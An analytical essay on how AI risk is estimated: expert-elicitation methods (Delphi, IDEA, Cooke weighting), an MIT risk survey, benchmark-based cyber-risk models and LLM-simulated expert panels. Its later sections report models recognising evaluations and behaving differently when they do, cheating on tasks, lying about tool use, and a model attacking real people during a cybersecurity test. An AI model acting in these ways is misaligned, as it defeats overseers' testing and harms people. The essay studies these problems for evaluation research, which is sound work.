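In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers.

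Narayanan and Kapoor start from how people justify a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no reliable theory, so they argue that forecasters are guessing. The tournament's organisers recorded the forecasters' reasoning, and Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer. Wording and timing can also affect forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that different framings of the same question can move experts' predicted dates for advanced AI by 10 to 15 years.

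Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot, in practice, reveal a habit of overestimating tiny risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of a large set of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly overstates the rarest risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for anyone to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better log score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

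That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only 1% of those questions concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. A check limited to rare events needs far fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, they have probably overstated the risks, because the chance of that result would be only 4.9% if 1% were right (0.99³⁰⁰). Such a check could show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether they exaggerate the risk of extinction by AI, which resembles none of the other events. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that risk, which is the one that matters to them, and the tournament's near-zero correlations support them.

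Narayanan and Kapoor have weaker evidence that the estimates are too high. They suspect, plausibly, that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. They also argue that log loss leads uncertain forecasters to answer near the top of their range, because it penalizes underestimates so severely. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by answering 0.505%, the average of the two, which is the overall probability those beliefs imply. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if governments use any of these numbers, they should prefer the superforecasters', because forecasting specialists usually outperform experts in a subject. The tournament's later results showed no such advantage overall, and on AI the superforecasters were further off.

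A common reply is that governments have to act, or decline to act, whatever the quality of the estimates. Consider a safety measure that would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth:

expected benefit = probability × 0.1 × $10 trillion = probability × $1 trillion.

The measure is worth $3.8 billion if the probability is 0.38% and $30 billion if it is 3%. A $1 billion measure is worthwhile on either estimate, so the government doesn't need to decide which is right, but a $10 billion measure is worthwhile only on the higher one. A government that rejects the $1 billion measure as too expensive is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%, even if it refuses to give an estimate.

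One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar objection. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. The reader asked whether policies should not also do good if the risk is high, since it could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that restrictions burden people who may reasonably doubt the danger, so in fairness those who propose them should have to justify their numbers. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant, but it does not show that the risk is low.

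Sarma and colleagues propose a compromise between ignoring the estimates and treating them as measurements, and it suits the evidence better than either. Defence planners prepare for an invasion or a terrorist attack without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could plan for several AI scenarios in the same way. They would still have to decide how much to spend on each scenario, which depends partly on how likely it is and partly on whether the spending would help. A probability of catastrophe alone does not show whether spending would help, so Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how the outlook would change under different policies. For milder harms, such as fraud or data leaks, researchers could later score the forecast for whichever policy the government adopted.

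## Testing expert panels when the outcome cannot be observed

Forecasts of benchmark scores resolve within months, but an estimate of catastrophic risk may never resolve. If a panel puts the risk of some disaster at 1% a year, researchers would need 299 independent disaster-free years to reject the estimate as too high at the 5% level (0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495), by the calculation used earlier for 300 unrelated events.

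Even after 299 years, we would often be unable to tell that the panel had exaggerated the risk. If the true annual risk is 0.5%, half the panel's estimate, the chance of 299 years without a disaster is only 22% (0.995²⁹⁹). Watching 300 companies for one year would not be a reliable substitute, because many of them use the same few AI models and one flaw could affect them all.

When researchers cannot observe the outcome, they can test the procedure that produced the expert panel's estimate. They do this with proxy questions, which resemble the original question but have answers the researchers can check.

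### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It works as follows:

1. A facilitator gives every expert the same question and briefing.
2. Each expert answers alone and writes down their reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without names.
4. The experts revise their answers privately. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle, then usually reports the mean or median.

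Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or confident expert to dominate a Delphi panel. The main drawback of the method is the time it takes. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites an estimate that three rounds take three to four months.

There is fairly consistent evidence that Delphi groups are more accurate than a simple average of people's separate answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. But the laboratory versions of Delphi often differed from the original method, and the review found no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group.

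In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first investigate the question alone. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. For example, an expert might answer 30%, with a range of 20% to 40% and 70% confidence. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording but does not ask them to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically.

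*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which discussion made answers more accurate. When the second estimates are more accurate than the first, IDEA has outperformed a simple average of the first estimates, though extra time to think may explain part of the improvement.

### Cooke's Classical Model

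Delphi and IDEA panels usually give every expert equal weight. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, analysts give more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These are proxy questions from the experts' own field, and the analysts know the answers or soon will.

For each question, an expert states a low, a middle and a high value, which are the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the truth will be below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

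Suppose an overconfident expert's counts are 6, 4, 4 and 6. The expert's score for statistical accuracy is the probability of a record at least this far from the expected one if the expert's percentiles were right, which here is little more than one in a million. The analysts multiply this by a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert with an accuracy of 0.40 and an informativeness of 1 scores 0.40, and one with 0.10 and 2 scores 0.20, so the first gets twice the weight of the second, while the overconfident expert gets almost no weight.

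*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) analysed 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. The records of 383 experts (74%) were statistically inconsistent with the percentiles they had given, so it makes sense to test experts before relying on their ranges.

The researchers set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions, then scored the weighted and equal-weight panels on the rest. The weighted panel had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of the weighted panel scoring higher in at least 42 studies would be less than one in five million.

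The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weighting did better on statistical accuracy alone, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.43. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid surprises might therefore prefer equal weights.

Weighting also improved the panels' best guesses. The simple average of experts' middle values was typically 1.57 times as far from the truth as the weighted panel's best guess. Weighting therefore reduced the error by about 36%, although Cooke and colleagues call this a 58% improvement.

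Part of that gain came from a better way of combining answers. Suppose one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Analysts can instead combine the experts' whole probability distributions, which keeps both possibilities open. The weighted panels' error was only about 18% smaller than that of equal-weight panels that did this. The comparison also appears to test the weights on the same questions used to set them, which favours weighting.

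### The dispute over weighting

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that weighting experts unequally was unlikely to help much, because expertise is hard to measure reliably and validly. They wanted controlled experiments to settle the question, whereas Cooke relied mainly on data from real panels.

One of Cooke's own examples supports their doubts about reliability. A study of sea-level rise had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When the analysts set the weights using different sets of 13 of these questions, the weights of seven experts each ranged from zero to 100%.

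Cooke and colleagues reply that the differences in performance between experts are real. They shuffled each panel's answers at random to create imaginary experts, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

This is good evidence that some experts are better than others. Someone can accept that and still prefer equal weights, because ten questions are too few to show how much the experts differ. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that equal weighting assumes experts do not differ. The result in 42 of 49 studies is a better argument for unequal weights, because it shows that the weights helped on questions the analysts had not used to set them.

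Weighting experts by their test performance is harder to validate for AI risk, because the 49 studies tested the weights on more questions of the same kind as those used to set them. An expert who knows how much ransomware victims paid last year may have no special insight into whether AI will enable an attack that kills a million people. Weighting would help only if skill at the first kind of question predicts skill at the second, and there appears to be no evidence on whether it does.

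### The MIT survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run for MIT between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and other experts' anonymous reasons. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

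On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no safeguards specific to AI. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks remained above 10%.

A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equally bad. In their result, "catastrophic" therefore does not necessarily mean more than a million deaths.

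The averages may also hide disagreement among the experts. If 80% of them gave a catastrophe a 2% chance and the other 20% gave it 45%, the average would be 10.6%, although most of the panel thought it very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

The study did little to validate these probabilities. Six experts tested the harm scale beforehand by thinking aloud as they used it, which helps show whether people understand the scale. Afterward, the researchers compared the results with forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent to within an order of magnitude. This check is very loose, because any figure from 1% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 10%. The survey included no calibration questions, and Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.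 They also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI.

Yet a policy argument already uses the survey's probability estimates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, states that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. That conclusion depends on the estimates being roughly right, whereas the survey's ranking of risks could be useful even if the estimates are all too high.

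If no catastrophe happens by the five-year deadline in late 2030, that could be moderately strong evidence against the estimates or hardly any, depending on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of no catastrophe by then would be only 15% (0.9¹⁸). If the less likely catastrophes could happen only alongside the most likely one, it would be 78.5%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated but did not ask for a combined probability.

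### From benchmark scores to cyber risk

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on what this means. One approach is to ask experts what a model's benchmark score implies about real attacks.

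Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran a two-hour pilot workshop in which experts considered a criminal group that wants to create malware and has a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts estimated the group's chance of success with a language model, given the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their estimates were 30–35% for the AI models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

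Seven experts completed the workshop in two groups that received the same information. The researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The remaining answers for the fourth task show what discussion did:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | Average after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 58% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

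Agreement increased within each group while the groups moved further apart. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. Group B thought isolated exercises reveal little about messy real operations. If the company had convened only one group, it would have seen a fairly united panel and no sign that another would answer so differently.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model uses the same basic formula:

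expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack.

The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using published data and case studies. They then obtained estimates of how the factors would change as AI solved harder tasks in Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Finally, they repeatedly drew random values from the experts' distributions to produce a range for the total harm.

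Nine specialists used a version of IDEA to estimate inputs for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to imitate five kinds of specialist. One human expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values, and one expert reviewed each set of figures for attacks without AI. Nobody compared a model's total with observed losses.

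In the ransomware scenario, the probabilities given by human and simulated experts differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less danger from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

In two of the nine scenarios, the results implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected harm. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the apparent reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. They gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which removed some of the very harmful outcomes and so lowered the average. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

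### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. In their full method, one language model answers as several specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another instance, acting as facilitator, summarises their answers and asks them to revise. The runs reported in the paper cost about $530 in total, so an organisation could afford to repeat an assessment whenever the evidence changed.

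The researchers first had panels predict scores that were already known. For Cybench and CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, they hid one AI agent's overall score and showed the panel the other agents' scores. For BountyBench, they hid an agent's score on one of three kinds of task (finding, exploiting or repairing flaws). This test used a single round with five simulated specialists, so it did not evaluate the Delphi process of feedback and revision.

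| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores to predict | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Correlation with true scores, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with true scores, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 | 5.7 points | 4.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 points | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Average error when predicting the mean of the other agents | 12.3 points | 20.0 points | 16.7 points |

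The panels clearly beat the simple rule, but that rule is a weak baseline because it does not distinguish between agents. A regression that predicted each agent's score from its results on another benchmark would be a stronger one. The correlation for BountyBench also overstates the panels' skill, because agents repaired far more flaws than they found and anyone who knew this would get a high correlation. Within each kind of task, the average correlation was 0.71.

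Memorisation is not the main explanation. When the researchers asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without seeing the other results, the average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, several times larger than in the main test.

Lorenz and Fritz next removed information from the briefing, since a panel that reasons from evidence should do worse without it. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. The correlations probably turned negative because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores and hiding a low score raises it, so a panel that guesses near that average will tend to give lower estimates for higher scores.

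Most of the improvement came from giving the panels the agents' names, while a description of the benchmark alone hardly helped. The panels therefore seem to have relied mainly on what they knew about the relative strength of well-known AI models. Using that knowledge is legitimate, but it is a narrower skill than judging risk.

The researchers also repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise with newer measurements of the ice sheets added, and GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11–28%. The change shows that the panel responded to the measurements, but not that it responded by the right amount. A useful further test would be to add irrelevant facts, which should leave the estimates unchanged.

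The panels were much worse at expressing uncertainty. Each simulated specialist gave a plausible range, and those ranges contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals. If an analyst entered them into a risk model as 90% ranges, the model's total would look more certain than it is.

Agreement among the simulated specialists is also weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. In the ransomware study, estimates from different specialists simulated by the same language model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and feedback reduced this to 0.5. When different language models simulated the same specialist, their estimates differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it. An organisation would therefore learn more about the uncertainty by using several language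 models than by simulating more specialists with one model.

### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz compared their full method with three human studies: the malware pilot, the ransomware panel and the 2019 study of sea-level rise. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The close match with Group A is hard to interpret because it means GPT-5.1 disagreed with Group B, and nobody knows which group was right.

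The largest differences in the ransomware study concerned quantities without an upper limit. These are the final median estimates for an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks, with the product of the two medians as a rough total:

| Panel | Attackers | Yearly attempts per attacker | Total yearly attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
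| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The totals from the two language models differ by a factor of 19, and they do not yet include estimates of the chance of success or the damage. Both panels listed similar limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so a manager who read only their reasons might not have noticed how much the totals differed.

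The ransomware study also shows how feedback can spread a mistake. The briefing listed an average ransom of $550,000 for victims who pay and a payment rate of 30%. The question was meant to be about the amount per paying victim, but four of the five specialists in each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. One Claude Opus 4.1 specialist read the question as intended and estimated $575,000, then lowered its estimate to $275,000 after learning that the first was unusually high. Clearer wording removed the problem. The researchers found the cause because they could read the models' reasoning and rerun the question, which would be slow and expensive with human experts.

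In the sea-level study, both language models estimated that the ice sheets would contribute about 65 millimetres by 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human median of 120. Across all three studies, panels agreed most when their estimates stayed close to known starting figures and least when they had to extrapolate.

### Why success on benchmarks may not carry over to attacks

Predicting a missing benchmark score is mostly interpolation, because the panel sees 19 or more comparable results and the missing score usually falls within their range. The largest errors on CyberGym occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent in the briefing, so the panel had to extrapolate. Estimating the effect of a future AI on ransomware also requires extrapolation, but without a list of comparable attacks to start from.

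A benchmark also keeps its tasks fixed, whereas people in a real attack adapt. Criminals choose weaker targets, companies repair flaws and the police arrest gang members. A panel could rank 20 AI models perfectly by hacking skill without knowing how many more criminals would take up ransomware. That number can matter more than the ranking, as the factor of 19 shows.

These tests can also miss systematic errors. If a panel made every estimate five times too high, it would still rank the risks correctly, its estimates would correlate perfectly with the truth, and it could respond correctly to added or removed evidence. It might even agree with human experts who shared the same bias. Only the size of its errors on known quantities could reveal the problem, and a panel that is accurate about benchmark percentages could still be wrong by a factor of five about the number of attackers. Lorenz and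 Fritz accept that a reliable method must pass their tests but that passing them cannot prove an estimate is right.

### A feasible trial of elicitation methods

Researchers could compare the methods directly by randomly assigning experts to them. In a basic version, specialists in AI and cybersecurity would form panels of five. Half of the panels would use IDEA. In the other half, each member would spend the same amount of time reconsidering the questions alone, and the researchers would average their answers. Researchers could also add a third group that uses Delphi.

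Everyone would first answer 15 calibration questions and give initial estimates for the main questions, before learning which method they would use. The calibration answers would let researchers apply Cooke's weights to every panel and compare them with equal weights, without recruiting anyone else. The initial estimates would make the trial smaller. If a panel's initial and final errors have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the initial errors removes 64% of the variation between panels. To detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations with 80% power:

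panels per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − 0.8²) ÷ 0.6² = 15.7, or about 17 after allowing for a small sample.

Comparing two methods would require 34 panels. About a fifth of the MIT experts did not complete all three rounds, so researchers should recruit six specialists for each panel, or 204 in all, which is fewer than the 272 in the MIT survey. Adding Delphi as a third method would raise the total to 306.

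The main questions should have answers that nobody can look up and that will be available within about six months. They could be of three kinds:

- the benchmark scores of AI models that are not yet public
- the results of unpublished experiments in which professional testers attack a practice network with or without AI
- the number of ransomware cases that a named agency will record over the next six months.

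Researchers can score probabilities with the rules used for forecasting tournaments. For quantities, each panel would give a 90% range, and a suitable score is:

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the truth falls outside it.

Lower scores are better. If the true value is 45, a range from 20 to 40 scores 120, which is its width of 20 plus 20 times the 5 by which it missed. A range from 10 to 60 contains the true value and scores only its width, 50. Narrow ranges therefore improve a panel's score only if they usually contain the true value. For quantities that could vary by a factor of ten or more, such as the number of attacks, researchers should apply the formula to logarithms so that one very large number does not determine the result.

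Panels of language models could answer from the same briefings at little extra cost, if they answer before the results appear in their training data or online. Researchers should also include a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend.

Researchers could use the three kinds of question to test how far the benefit of Cooke's weights extends. They would set the weights using benchmark questions alone, then check whether the weights still help with the experiments and the ransomware cases. If the benefit shrinks at each step, there is little reason to expect any of it to remain when the same experts estimate the risk of a catastrophe. If it stays constant, expecting it to remain is more reasonable, but still an extrapolation.

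## Judging whether a result carries over to real use

Even a well-run trial of expert panels would show only how its own experts did on the questions they were given. A company reading about a trial has different staff, less time and usually a newer AI model, so it must judge how far the result applies to its own work.

### Students and professionals

Students took part in most of the experiments on finding hazards. Professionals often perform better, as they did when both groups scored software flaws. But a company choosing a method needs to know whether the method would improve professionals' work as much as it improved students'.

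Suppose students find 30% of a system's hazards without a checklist and 45% with one, because it reminds them to consider data leaks. Professionals who always consider data leaks might improve only from 60% to 62%. But professionals could gain more than students if the checklist consists of brief hints that only experienced people know how to follow up.

The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns the method among both students and professionals and compares the gains. A separate trial with professionals is easier to arrange, but readers can misinterpret it. Suppose recall rises by 0.12 among students, with a standard error of 0.03, and by 0.04 among professionals, with a standard error of 0.05. Only the students' gain is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the method fails for professionals. The 95% interval for the difference between the two gains runs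 from about −0.03 to 0.19, so the gains could be equal. The interval for the professionals' gain runs from −0.06 to 0.14, so a company would need a larger trial to know whether to adopt the method.

### Short exercises and organisational work

In most experiments, people examined a small system for a few hours and had nothing else to do. Assessors at work have deadlines, and they must persuade managers who want to release the product to accept their findings. A method's effect may also change over time. An engineer who reads every item on a new checklist may be ticking items off without reading them six months later, while a complicated method may become more useful with practice.

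A simplified exercise can make a danger look larger or smaller than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and unlike most companies' networks, it had no real users or cloud services. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. But a human directing the models, or a larger budget, might have made the attacks more effective. A British cybersecurity official warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

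To close this gap, researchers could randomise teams that are assessing real products and follow them until they have used the method several times. The researchers would compare the faults found in the first and last months and record how many the company fixed. If the gains resembled those in a two-hour exercise, other results from such exercises would become more credible.

### Models that recognise tests

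Audits and benchmarks have an additional problem, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

This does not mean that 96% of the results were wrong. The model may have considered the possibility and rejected it, or behaved the same way regardless. The error depends on how much recognition changes behaviour as well as how often it occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 5% of real ones:

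misbehaviour in tests = 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.4%

misbehaviour in use = 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%.

The test understates the problem sevenfold. If suspicion had no effect on the model's behaviour, the two rates would be equal.

Developers should therefore report the effect of test recognition. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic has not done so adequately. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and linked recognition of the test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, Anthropic said little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

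Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether AI agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave better when they know they are being watched.

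The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded in 22.8%, perhaps because it took the warning for an attacker's trick. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment that varied what models were told about the test. Naming the right purpose and naming a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions, while saying only that it was a test made no significant difference. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, because the test cases and real cases in that comparison matched only approximately.

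A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, had a more familiar result. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line mentioned behaviour and so gave a clue to the test's purpose.

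If a model recognises that it is being tested, this can bias results in either direction, so researchers can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. A better approach is to add or remove clues that it is a test at random and measure the change in behaviour. Researchers can't just discard the cases in which a model mentions a test, because the remaining cases may differ in other ways and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

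*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises against excusing bad behaviour in a test because the model wrote that it thought the situation was simulated. The paper investigates an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

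A model's ability to recognise tests can also distort a comparison between two audit methods. Suppose one team of auditors uses exam-like questions and another uses realistic conversations, and the model hides a fault only from the first team. The realistic method is better at finding the fault in this model, but its advantage could disappear with a later model that recognises both kinds of test.

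### Comparing predicted and measured misbehaviour

The most direct way to close the gap between test and deployment is to predict how often a model will misbehave, release it and measure the actual rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for several of OpenAI's models:

1. They took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
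2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. A language model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind became the forecast.
4. After the release, the same language model checked real conversations with the new model in the same way.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

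| Misbehaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for information. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast rate and 3.2 times what a forecast of no change would have given. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools worked. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

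The main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, and the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. For behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual tests in seven (54%). This difference overstates the simulation's advantage in practice, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the usual tests in 16. Three of the usual tests' misses also involved extremist content, where those tests had found no failures in any model and so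 predicted no change.

The timing of the forecasts also matters. Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The simulation's forecast rates were not significantly more accurate than estimates from the usual tests in the original forecasts (p = 0.13), but they were in the revised ones (p = 0.006). Correcting an error in the estimates from the usual tests raised the latter p-value to 0.047, and the team does not treat this corrected result as confirmatory.

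The simulation solved much of the recognition problem. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Another limit of the study is that the same language model checked the simulated and real conversations. Both rates would omit any kind of deception the model can't detect, and the forecast would still look accurate. The simulation also provides little information about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. A stronger test would use independent graders, models from another company, and forecasts that nobody revises after the release.

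### Old and new models

A test that works on one generation of models may not work on the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that environments that seem realistic to current models may look artificial to their successors. The Fable experiment shows how quickly this can happen. Only four days earlier, peralice had said that current models didn't react to signs that an environment was artificial.

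Researchers can close this gap by randomly assigning participants to old or new models in the same trial. But repeating a trial takes time. Active Site's trial of novices in a biology laboratory took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a METR essay by one of the trial's authors. Companies released four frontier models during the trial.

The essay identifies a shortage of skilled people, especially to run operations, as a bigger obstacle than money. Leading biology benchmarks cost comparable sums, from an estimated $0.4 million for a virology test to $2.9 million for the broader LAB-Bench. The essay also suggests that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once participants have been recruited. That is true if participants can choose between models, but measuring each model's effect separately requires a separate group of participants for each one.

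Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, so they can't run a controlled trial for every model. METR's essay proposes running trials about every six months to check the faster benchmarks that companies would use in between. Suppose the trials show that a model scoring 60% on a benchmark raises novices' success rate by 2 percentage points, and one scoring 80% raises it by 10. A company could then estimate that a new model scoring 70% would raise it by about 6 points.

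This plan is sensible, but new models tend to score higher than the ones in the last trial, so companies will often have to extrapolate instead of estimating between known points. A trial as small as Active Site's also couldn't reliably distinguish a gain of 2 points from one of 10, so the regular trials would have to be larger or combine their data.

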